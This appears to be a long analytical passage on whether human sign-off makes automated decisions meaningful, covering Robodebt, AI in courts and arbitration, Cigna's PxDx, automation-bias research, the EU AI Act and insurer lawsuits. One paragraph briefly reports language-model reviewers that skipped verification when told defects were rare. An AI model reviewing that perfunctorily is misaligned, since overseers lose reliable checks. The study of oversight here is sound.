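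In November 2019 the government conceded a case brought by Deanna Amato, a former benefit recipient, and the Federal Court declared the debt against her invalid. When Justice Murphy approved a class action settlement in 2021, he said the government had unlawfully asserted A$1.76 billion in debts against about 433,000 people. The settlement included A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

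The Robodebt debts were invalid because the average was not adequate evidence, whether a person or a computer calculated it. If an official had checked the arithmetic and signed each notice, the debts would still have been unlawful. To prevent them, that official would have needed the authority to refuse to use the average and the time to ask for payslips. Robodebt also shows the limits of individual appeals. The French rule would have given each person who objected a human reviewer, but it would not by itself have made the agency apply the reviewer's conclusion to later claimants.

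### Australia's reforms

A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported on the scheme in July 2023 and called it "neither fair nor legal". It recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, under which people would have a clear way to seek review, agencies would explain in plain language on their websites how they use automation, and outside experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on such a framework in November 2024.

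Parliament has dealt more directly with the problem of appeals that changed nothing. In October 2024 a new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one. It must publish decisions that have significant implications for government policy or administration, and a special panel can hear cases that raise issues of wider importance. The next claimant's lawyer should now be able to find a ruling like Carney's, and a department would find it harder to pay one person and carry on as before.

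From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law will also require organisations to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs. The duty covers decisions a program makes alone and those in which it does something substantially and directly related to the decision. It therefore applies even where a person signs the decision, unlike the strictest French conditions. But a privacy policy describes only types of decision, so Pintarich could not have learned from one that nobody had read the letter sent to him.

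### Judges and the final decision

Some court orders already have no real human author. German courts use computers to issue payment orders for undisputed debts, without examining whether the money is owed. The debtor can stop the procedure by objecting within two weeks, without giving reasons, and the claim can then go to a judge. This arrangement is defensible because objecting takes almost no effort, but a debtor who ignores the order can end up with an enforceable debt that no one has examined.

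The EU's AI Act goes further for contested cases, classing as high-risk any AI system intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. The reason given in Recital 61 is that AI may support judges, but the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". The recital also covers arbitration and similar services if their results have legal effects, but excludes purely ancillary tasks such as removing names from judgments before publication.

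A recital can't create a duty on its own, and none of the Act's articles repeats this sentence. "Human-driven" is also vague. A judge who decides the case and has software write up the reasons has clearly driven the decision, while one who only corrects the spelling in a complete draft has not, even though the signature on both judgments would look the same.

Guidance from the judges themselves is more specific, but they disagree about how close AI may come to the reasons:

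- **England and Wales.** The judiciary's guidance, which it updated twice in 2025, holds judges personally responsible for everything produced in their name. It accepts AI for summarising text, advises against it for legal research and analysis, and does not generally oblige judges to disclose their preparatory work.
- **New South Wales.** Under guidelines in force since February 2025, judges should not use generative AI to formulate reasons for judgment or to assess the evidence beforehand.
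- **US federal courts.** Interim guidance from July 2025 warns against delegating core judicial functions, including deciding cases, and makes users accountable for all work done with AI.
- **California.** Each state court that allows generative AI had to adopt a policy on its use by 15 December 2025.

The rule in New South Wales keeps reasoning and writing together, because judges often discover while drafting that an argument doesn't work. A judge who starts from a fluent AI draft may never notice the problem. The English approach is more practical in a busy court, but it relies on the judge's conscience, because a losing party who is never told that AI was involved can't object to it.

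Judges can disclose their use of AI, as the British tax judge Christopher McNall did in *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025). He explained that an AI tool had summarised the parties' documents, that he had checked the summaries, and that he alone had decided the application and was responsible for the text.

### Challenges to rulings drafted with AI

Colombia's Constitutional Court has examined the question most fully, in a case where a mother wanted a health insurer to waive fees for her autistic son's treatment. In January 2023 a judge in Cartagena ruled for the boy and included in the judgment several questions he had asked ChatGPT, along with its answers.

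In judgment T-323 of 2024, the Constitutional Court considered whether a judge's use of a chatbot had violated due process. The court found no violation because the judge had reached the decision and set out the reasons for it before consulting the chatbot, so AI had not replaced the judge. It still called for transparency and for the output to be checked, and told the judiciary's governing council to issue guidelines.

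The court therefore decided the case on the order of events, much as the court in *Pintarich* relied on the mental process. A conclusion reached first and embellished later is the judge's own. This test is sensible but hard for outsiders to apply, since usually only the judge knows which came first.

American challenges have relied on visible mistakes. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out invented quotations or wrong facts. The judges later told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search engine, in the other. Both drafts had gone out before the usual review. The same summer, in *Shahid v. Esaam*, the Georgia Court of Appeals set aside a divorce order that relied on non-existent cases. The husband's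 lawyer had drafted the order, and the trial judge had signed it.

These rulings were set aside because they contained errors. As AI systems make fewer such errors, it will be harder to detect that a judge didn't read a draft, and a party will seldom be able to prove it from the text.

### An award drafted by AI and approved by an arbitrator

Arbitration is private judging that the parties agree to, and the winner can enforce the arbitrator's award much like a court judgment. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large non-profit provider, launched an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. Both sides have to agree to use it.

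The parties upload their arguments and evidence. The software summarises each side's claims, and the parties can check the summaries for accuracy. The software then assesses the merits and drafts an award, drawing on its training on more than 1,500 earlier construction cases. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues the award.

The check by the parties is an advantage over most of the systems described so far. If the woman with the broken hip could have corrected a summary of her file on day 12, she could have added the infection before anyone made a decision. The human arbitrator is in a more difficult position because, like the Nevada referee, the arbitrator starts from a finished draft, and the service is meant to save time and money.

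Some countries require the arbitrator's approval. Under French law, only a natural person can be an arbitrator, and online arbitration services may not rely solely on automated processing. If they use an algorithm, they must tell the parties and get their express consent.

The arbitrator's approval also matters because courts rarely correct an award afterwards. American judges can set one aside for reasons such as fraud, evident bias or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, but generally not because the arbitrator got the facts or the law wrong. If a construction firm lost because the software misread an invoice and the arbitrator missed the error, it would probably have no remedy.

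*LaPaglia v. Valve Corp.* raises the question of whether an arbitrator's undisclosed use of AI is grounds for setting an award aside. In April 2025, a customer of the video-game company Valve, who had lost most of his claim in an ordinary AAA arbitration, asked a federal court in California to annul the award. He alleged that the arbitrator had exceeded his powers by leaving the decision to ChatGPT. His evidence included facts in the award that did not appear in the record, and ChatGPT's opinion that a passage looked machine-written. That opinion is weak evidence because chatbots are unreliable at recognising such text. Parties who choose the AAA's AI arbitrator could not make the same complaint, since they agreed to have software draft the award, but they could still object if the promised human arbitrator had not reviewed the draft.

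## Whether the person who signs really decides

Parties to an arbitration can rarely find out how long the arbitrator spent on an AI-written draft. Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, kept figures on how long its doctors spent on reviews, and journalists obtained some of them.

In 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported with The Capitol Forum that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), uses a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses that justify each one. Software compares the codes on a bill with the list and pays if they match. If they don't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor who works for Cigna. Former Cigna doctors said they signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients'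 files, and one described clearing 50 in ten seconds.

The total time is easy to work out:

300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours.

At five minutes a case, the same refusals would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of about 78 doctors for the two months. The doctors may have read some files properly, but 100 hours is enough for only 1,200 five-minute reviews, or 0.4% of the total, even if all the other refusals took no time.

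### Why Cigna built the system

Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary medical refusal, with a nurse's screening and a doctor's review, can cost a few hundred dollars. Many of the claims were for about that much, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay them. The formula for the rehabilitation claim also shows that an insurer saves money by approving everything when a review costs as much as the claim. At $160 an hour, however, 1.2 seconds of a doctor's time costs about five cents, which makes refusing small claims worthwhile.

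In 2014 Cigna considered adding to the list a nerve test that it had been paying for without any review. It added the test after its staff estimated that the change would lead to more than 17,800 refusals a year, save about $2.4 million and "create a negative customer experience".

Cigna used a PxDx refusal to deny Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, payment for a $350 vitamin D test. The refusal letter said the test was not medically necessary, although it had confirmed a deficiency. According to Cigna's records, the medical director who signed the letter refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, or roughly 3,000 per working day. Van Terheyden appealed, and a different Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An external reviewer then found the test necessary, seven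 months after he had taken it, and Cigna paid.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a longer rebuttal, Cigna says that PxDx covers only about 50 inexpensive tests and procedures, that it pays 94% of the claims automatically, and that medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match. Cigna also argues that the system denies no care, because patients have already had the treatment. It says their doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code, and doctors in its network should not bill patients for a refused one.

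The 94% figure shows that most claims went through smoothly, but the dispute is about how doctors handled the rest. Cigna's account of that work contradicts what its former doctors said and is hard to reconcile with an average of 1.2 seconds. The company did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers.

Cigna's comparison with Medicare is more persuasive. Medicare also rejects bills that carry the wrong diagnosis code, and checking a code takes no medical training. But Cigna told van Terheyden that his test was not medically necessary, a judgement that many states reserve for a clinician. It could have told him instead that the code on his bill did not match its list. Maryland's insurance regulator said that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law. Patients have sued Cigna over the practice.

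In a July 2023 statement, Cigna described PxDx as software but "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". Its chief executive, David Cordani, told Congress in early 2026 that AI is "never used for a denial", according to KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*. Both statements could be true even if doctors sign without reading. A law that requires human review only when an insurer uses AI might therefore not cover PxDx. Arizona's rule would cover it, because the rule applies whatever tools the insurer uses.

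### How well people check a machine's advice

If the former employees are right, the PxDx doctors did not check anything. Other reviewers look at the case but accept the machine's output without checking it properly, a tendency known as automation bias.

In 2022 Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded from existing research that people cannot do the job these policies give them. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes Green's further objection that such policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm. It also cites a review of more than a hundred experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks. Adding a person lowered accuracy when the AI was better than the people, but when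 the AI was not better, the combination did better than either alone.

That comparison sets a high standard, since a person using AI can do better than a person alone and still do worse than the AI alone. But it matters for sign-off, because as software improves, a human reviewer becomes more likely to make the average decision worse.

Experiments with planted errors show more directly what reviewers miss. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made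 up the product, so the result does not depend on how capable AI was at the time.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors, each with 20 hours of AI training, diagnosed six written cases. They could consult advice from GPT-4o, a model OpenAI has since replaced. Half of the doctors received advice with serious errors in three of the cases. They scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the doctors who received sound advice. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants chose to consult the advice. Because every doctor had access to AI, the trial measured the harm done by bad advice but not whether the doctors would have done better alone.

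Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tried to reduce the problem, using a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. There were again six cases, three of them with planted errors. One group of the 72 doctors saw only the advice. The other also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three AI models. The doctors with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The traffic light is also a machine output that doctors may trust too much, and a green light on bad advice could make them more likely to follow it.

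Missing information is a particular danger when software summarises a file. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors checked AI-drafted messages to patients. They caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and missed omissions about as often as false statements. If the summary of the rehabilitation claim left out the wound infection, a doctor who read only the summary would have no reason to look for it.

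A length-of-stay forecast is especially hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. A later biopsy may reveal a radiologist's mistake, but if the insurer stops paying on day 14 and the woman goes home, nobody will learn how long she would have needed in the rehabilitation home.

### Following too little and still going wrong

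Reviewers can also fail even when they ignore much of the advice. In 2023 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each participant chose between two applicants for a job or loan 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. Participants earned more if they picked applicants who had performed well.

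One group decided alone, a second had advice from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a program that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the program could lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the fair and discriminatory programs equally often. Even when a program graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The advice still affected which applicants they chose. Participants without AI favoured women, those with the fair program treated men and women about equally, and those with the discriminatory program favoured men and disadvantaged Italians. The fair program did not reduce bias based on nationality.

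Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The participants overrode the programs partly to suit their own preferences. In later interviews, some said they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override. An insurer's doctor may feel similar pressure to favor the company if it measures how many days of care each doctor approves.

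People followed automated advice more closely in a University of Washington experiment described in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview, and their choices reflected the racial bias that the researchers had built into the simulated recommendations. How much people defer evidently varies with the task and how they receive the advice.

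### When reviewers do catch errors

Some reviewers are very good at catching errors. *For the record*, a review of research on software that writes clinical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In a trial of AMIE, a medical AI system, general cardiologists found clinically significant invented information in 6.5% of its answers. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that cardiologists overseeing the system usually identified these errors, and that the two together made fewer errors overall.

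Evidence from a working clinic is also encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers looked for detectable differences between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and those of doctors who did not, and found no sign that doctors had copied its assessments.

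*Man and machine* (2026) reports that judges followed the recommendations of one risk-scoring tool 70% of the time. In a separate study of 62 judges, some outperformed the algorithm, perhaps because they were better at picking out what mattered in information it lacked.

The reviewers in these successes all seem to have had information besides the automated output. A clinician who checks a note of their own consultation remembers what the patient said, a cardiologist can compare the AI's answer with the scan, and the best judges seem to have used additional facts. The insurer's doctor has never met the woman with the broken hip, so the progress notes are the only independent source available. Without them, the doctor has little evidence to apply their expertise to.

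Almost all of this research comes from medicine, hiring and criminal justice, and much of it used invented cases. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) warns that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in real workplaces. The experiments show that competent people can miss obvious errors, but a regulator cannot use these results to determine how many a particular insurer's doctors miss.

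### Why successful appeals do not reveal the error rate

Appeal statistics seem to offer an easy check on sign-off, because they come from real refusals. Fewer than 10% of refused Medicare Advantage requests went to appeal in 2022, and nearly 82% of appeals succeeded in the study that Mello and colleagues cite. Cigna's Medicare Advantage members appealed about one refusal in five and won about 80% of the time, according to a congressional letter that ProPublica reported in May 2023. In other plans, patients appealed only about 0.2% of refusals in 2021, according to PBS News Hour. Cigna expected patients to appeal 5% of PxDx refusals.

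Suppose an insurer refuses 10,000 requests, patients appeal 20 of the refusals, and 18 appeals succeed. The 90% success rate covers only the appealed refusals, and nobody has looked again at the other 9,980. The insurer's overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% (18 cases), if those 9,980 refusals were all right, to 99.98% (9,998 cases), if they were all wrong.

In general, let a be the share of refusals that patients appeal and r the share of appeals that succeed. If appeal reviewers always decide correctly, the true error rate lies between

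a × r and 1 − a × (1 − r).

| Refusals | Appealed | Successful appeals | Possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented insurer | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% to 99.98% |
| All Medicare Advantage plans | About 10% | About 82% | 8% to 98% |
| Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans | About 20% | About 80% | 16% to 96% |

Even the lower figure may overstate how often the first doctor was wrong. A reviewer may reverse a refusal because the patient sent in a scan that the first doctor never had, and the first doctor may have judged the original file correctly.

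A random sample gives a much better estimate, because it includes people who did not appeal. In the federal inspectors' sample of Medicare Advantage refusals, 13% were wrong. If that rate and the appeal figures in the table applied to the same year, successful appeals would account for about 8 of the 13 percentage points, and only about 5% of the refusals that nobody appealed would have been wrong. On those assumptions, patients are good at judging which refusals to fight, which weakens Huq's concern that appeals mostly bring in undeserving cases.

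Cathy McMorris Rodgers, chair of the House committee that wrote to Cigna, suggested that if PxDx denials were reversed at similar rates, patients would be paying for care that Cigna should cover. That is possible, but the rates can't establish how many patients did. PxDx was used on claims for cheap tests that patients had already had, while the Medicare Advantage figures covered requests for approval before treatment.

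### What the EU's AI Act requires of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Bauer's summary in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes the article as also requiring them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

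On the evidence so far, awareness is a weak safeguard. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training, and the Joint Research Centre warned its participants about the discriminatory program.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. Deployers must also tell a person if a system covered by Annex III, the Act's main list of high-risk uses, makes or helps to make a decision about them.

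Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, points out that a regulator can see that an organisation appointed and trained an overseer, but not whether that person is really able to challenge the output. Baum and Laux add that there is no agreed threshold for effective oversight. Logs may help if they record what the overseer did as well as what the software produced.

Article 86 gives the person affected by a decision the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision rests on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, has legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the person's view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

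This right does not depend on whether the decision was solely automated, so an organisation can't avoid it by having a doctor sign. That largely answers Metikoš's criticism of the Amsterdam court, but only for uses on the list:

| Use of AI | In Annex III? |
|---|---|
| Assessing risk and setting prices for people who want life or health insurance | Yes |
| Deciding a policyholder's claim against a private insurer | Not listed |
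| Assessing risk or setting prices for car or home insurance | Not listed |
| Deciding, for a public authority, who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare | Yes |
| Helping a judge research and interpret facts and law or apply the law | Yes |

Claims handling is therefore missing. The words "risk assessment" in health insurance appear beside "pricing" and more naturally describe deciding whom to insure and at what price, though a lawyer might argue that they cover the 14-day forecast. If the woman with the broken hip has private insurance in Germany, she probably can't use Article 86 to ask about the forecast. She has a better case if she belongs to a public health fund, because the fund decides whether she can have an essential public service. She needs an explanation just as much in either case, so the distinction is hard to justify.

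An organisation can't escape the high-risk rules just by adding a person. Bauer reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines state this explicitly for cases where the person can't actually overturn the output. Simple code matching like PxDx would probably fall outside the Act altogether, because the Act's definition of AI isn't meant to cover systems that only apply rules written by people.

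The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. It is separate from the proposal to rewrite the GDPR's Article 22. Article 86 was not postponed, but it will probably have little practical effect before the new date because it depends on postponed rules for classifying high-risk systems.

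### Making a review mean something

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told KFF Health News that most of the state legislation he had seen would require a person to sign off on AI's proposals without specifying what that means. The legislation also doesn't establish how much review is enough, and Schwarcz expects people to become lazier over time and approve whatever the computer suggests. His criticism applies somewhat less to California and Washington, which list what the clinician must consider. Even there, a regulator needs a way to find out whether the clinician considered it.

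One method, as on appeal, is to have doctors record a provisional decision before they see the software's. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second, so an insurer would not have to give up the software's help. The insurer would also learn how much the forecast sways its doctors, which a high rate of agreement does not show. A doctor could defeat the method by writing "end payment" every time, so someone would have to compare the provisional decisions with the files.

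A minimum time is simpler to enforce. Requiring five minutes for each refusal would have made PxDx impossible in its existing form, at a cost of about $13 a case, or $4 million for the 300,000 cases. Five minutes is not long, since *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes just to edit an AI-drafted note. But a doctor can meet the minimum by leaving a file open while answering email. A minimum is therefore most useful for spotting reviews too short to have been real, and is a poor guide to the quality of longer ones.

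Limiting workload addresses the reason doctors hurry. At 15 minutes a file, a doctor can review 32 files in an eight-hour day. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled, which encourages speed even without a bonus for refusing claims. Reporting how many of a doctor's refusals were upheld on a second review would encourage more care.

### Planted errors, override rates and random samples

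An insurer can test its doctors much as the researchers did. It adds closed files with a false forecast to their queue, records how many the doctors catch, and removes the files before any letter goes out. The queue should also include proposed refusals that are correct, because otherwise a doctor who rejected every proposal would get a perfect score. If doctors caught 20 of 60 planted errors, their true detection rate would probably be between 21% and 45%, which is precise enough to reveal a serious problem.

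*Counting the Bandages* (2026) cautions that planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, so a good result proves less than a bad one. The paper also describes an experiment with language models as reviewers. When the reviewers were told that 3% of drafts were defective, though the true figure was 30%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When they were told the true figure, they checked every time. People may react differently, but the result fits the trial by Qazi and colleagues, in which doctors did better when they knew how far to trust the advice.

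Publishing how often doctors override the software would be cheap, and a rate near zero would be a reasonable ground for an inspection. The number is hard to interpret by itself, however. Let e be the share of the software's proposals that are wrong, c the share of those that doctors correct, and f the share of correct proposals that they mistakenly override. The override rate is

e × c + (1 − e) × f.

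The rate at which doctors override proposals doesn't show whether they are catching errors. If 10% of proposals are wrong, doctors who catch half of the errors and override no correct proposals will override 5% of all proposals, but so will doctors who catch no errors and override one correct proposal in 18. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals often departed from the advice and still did not stop the discrimination. A target for overrides would be worse than useless, because doctors could meet it by overriding proposals at random.

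The public may not be the best audience for override rates. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied a Dutch city's public register of its algorithms, including a tool that helps officials decide on welfare benefits. They cite findings that such registers disclose too little or are too technical for citizens. But having to fill in a register can make an organisation examine its own systems, and ombudsmen and campaign groups can use the entries on other people's behalf. Publishing override rates would probably be useful in the same ways.

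To learn how often refusals are wrong, a regulator has to have independent doctors re-examine a random sample, including refusals that nobody appealed, as the federal inspectors did. If 13% of a sample of 400 were wrong, the true rate would probably be between 10% and 16%. At 15 minutes a file, the reviews would take 100 hours, the same time that Cigna's doctors spent on all 300,000 refusals.

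## Who is liable when the appeal shows the decision was wrong

A regulator can use a random sample to estimate how often an insurer's refusals are wrong, but this doesn't help the patients who were refused. Suppose the woman with the broken hip couldn't afford the rehabilitation home herself and left on day 14. Four days later she fell in her kitchen and needed a second operation. The external reviewer then decided that the insurer should have paid for another week of daily care.

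She won her appeal, but the insurer may owe her nothing for that week because she had already left and never received a bill for it. She may also want an explanation, compensation for the fall, and discipline for anyone who was careless. These are separate responsibilities that often fall on different people. The table shows the usual position in the United States.

| | Correcting the refusal | Explaining it | Paying for the harm | Facing discipline |
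|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Must pay for care that the reviewer restores | Must give reasons and, in employer plans, the relevant records | Sometimes, within limits that depend on the plan | Regulators can fine it |
| Doctor who signed | Usually has no further say once the patient appeals | May have to testify in a lawsuit | Rarely | By the employer, and perhaps a medical board |
| Appeal reviewer | Can reverse the refusal | Gives reasons for upholding it | Rarely | By the employer, and perhaps a medical board |
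| Software vendor | Can only correct the program | Answers to the insurer under their contract | Uncertain | Has no professional licence to lose |

### The lawsuits over nH Predict

Patients have sued UnitedHealth and Humana, two of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, over naviHealth's forecasting program, nH Predict, which works much like the program in the rehabilitation claim. Neither court has decided whether the patients' allegations are true. The judges assumed they were, as American courts do at this stage, to decide whether the law would offer a remedy.

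*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* began in November 2023. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the nH Predict program in place of physicians and made employees follow it under threat of dismissal. They also allege that more than 90% of appealed refusals are reversed. People have circulated that figure online as the program's error rate, but appeals can't establish an error rate. UnitedHealth disputes the allegations. Its subsidiary Optum maintains that nH Predict supports care planning and that qualified physicians decide on medical necessity, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

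UnitedHealth promised in its policy documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" on members' care. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim allowed two of the seven claims to proceed because of that promise. They are for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith implied in every contract.

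Judge Tunheim dismissed the other five claims because federal Medicare standards displace state law on the same subject. To rule on bad faith, for example, the court would have had to judge whether UnitedHealth's process for deciding insurance claims was reasonable, and federal rules already regulate that process. The contract claims require the court only to compare what UnitedHealth promised with what it did. UnitedHealth broke its promise if software made the decision, even if the patient needed no more care.

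An insurer could avoid such claims in future by deleting the promise from its policies. It would still have to follow the federal rule requiring a health professional to review medical refusals, but its members would find that rule harder to enforce in court.

Medicare patients must normally finish a four-level appeal process before they sue, and none of these plaintiffs had. Judge Tunheim excused them for two reasons. Some had allegedly deteriorated or died after losing care, a harm that a later payment couldn't repair. UnitedHealth had also allegedly issued a new refusal whenever a patient won, and paid the few claims that reached the last stages, so that no case got to a judge.

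The Humana plaintiffs make the same allegation. One of them, Sharon Merkley, says Humana refused her the same care seven times within 30 days, each time after a successful appeal. If so, Humana reversed its refusals on appeal but did not change the practice that led to them.

In *Barrows v. Humana*, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky let four claims proceed (*Memorandum Opinion & Order*, 2025): breach of contract, breach of good faith, fraud and unjust enrichment, which means unfairly keeping someone else's money. Judge Tunheim had dismissed the unjust enrichment claim against UnitedHealth because it concerned medical payments owed to patients. The Humana plaintiffs based theirs on premiums they had paid for individual review by medical professionals, which they say they didn't get. Humana denies this, and says in the *Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a filing about how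 the case should proceed, that physician medical directors made every refusal of such care individually.

### What a broken promise is worth

Basing the claims on premiums keeps the Medicare rules from blocking them but changes what the plaintiffs can recover. Under this theory, Humana owes its members the difference between what they paid and what insurance without the promised review was worth. The proposed class for the contract claims includes everyone who bought a Humana Medicare Advantage plan, whether or not they filed an insurance claim.

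If a million members had each overpaid by $5 a month for a year, the insurer would owe $60 million. That might well change its behaviour, but each member would receive only $60. The woman who fell in her kitchen would get no more than a member who was never ill. Many Medicare Advantage plans charge no premium beyond Medicare's own, which could make an overpayment hard to prove.

UnitedHealth has also sought to rely on the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally refuse to award damages that would in effect change a price filed with or approved by a regulator. The patients' lawyers objected, and write in *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that one measure of the patients' damages is the "price premium" members paid. On 1 September 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to add to its defences.

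UnitedHealth's own records may be the plaintiffs' best chance of proving their case. In March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required the company to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, what it expected to save on post-hospital care by buying naviHealth, and how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended how long care should last. The company must also disclose how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the program. It can withhold the source code and underlying data, which the magistrate judge did not consider relevant to a contract claim. That seems right, because the promise was about who would decide, and UnitedHealth could break it even with a perfectly accurate program.

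The Humana case is moving slowly too. *Order* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 15 October 2026 to ask the judge for permission to represent the whole class. Humana has until 13 January 2027 to respond, and the plaintiffs have until 13 April to reply.

### When a doctor only pushes the button

When a doctor signs without reading, it is harder to say whether an insurer has kept a promise that doctors will decide. Cigna's lawyers addressed this question in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a suit over its code-matching system, PxDx. Cigna's doctors allegedly signed the system's refusals in batches. The patients' plans said that a medical director would determine medical necessity, and Cigna argued that it had followed the plans because doctors used PxDx to make the refusals.

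Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Cigna was in effect reading the plans as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", which conflicted with the plans' plain language. If the allegations are true, Cigna therefore breached its fiduciary duty to the plans' members.

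The judge applied the same reasoning to California's older rule that only a licensed professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. He also held that ERISA does not displace this rule, because the rule regulates insurance. On that view, state laws on who must sign a refusal can protect workers whose employers buy insurance, but not those in self-funded plans. Patients can enforce the rule themselves under California's general law against unfair business practices.

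The ruling helped fewer patients than its reasoning might suggest. Judge Drozd dismissed the legal claims that three of the six plaintiffs made about PxDx, because a Cigna medical officer swore that the company had not used the system on their insurance claims and they had no evidence to the contrary. A fourth plaintiff was too late to use the California law, partly because a letter he received in 2016 had mentioned PxDx. The judge also dismissed all six plaintiffs' legal claims for the unpaid bills because they had not identified the plan terms that covered their tests, but he allowed them to try again.

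The surviving parts of the lawsuit could lead to an order that changes how Cigna handles claims, but they might not get anyone's bill paid. Cigna has said the lawsuits over PxDx stem from a "fundamental misunderstanding" of the system, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In its formal answer of May 2025, Cigna (2025) repeated that PxDx is not an algorithm and denied violating ERISA. KFF reported a year later that the class actions over algorithms in claims denials were still pending.

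### How far courts defer to an employer plan

Most lawsuits under ERISA concern a single refusal, and the outcome can depend on how closely the judge reviews it. In *Firestone Tire & Rubber Co. v. Bruch* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that a judge should decide afresh whether a plan owes benefits unless the plan gives its administrator discretion. Employers and insurers responded by writing discretion into their plans, although some states now forbid such clauses in insurance policies. Where the clause applies, the judge asks only whether the administrator abused its discretion, so a patient can lose even if the judge would have approved her care.

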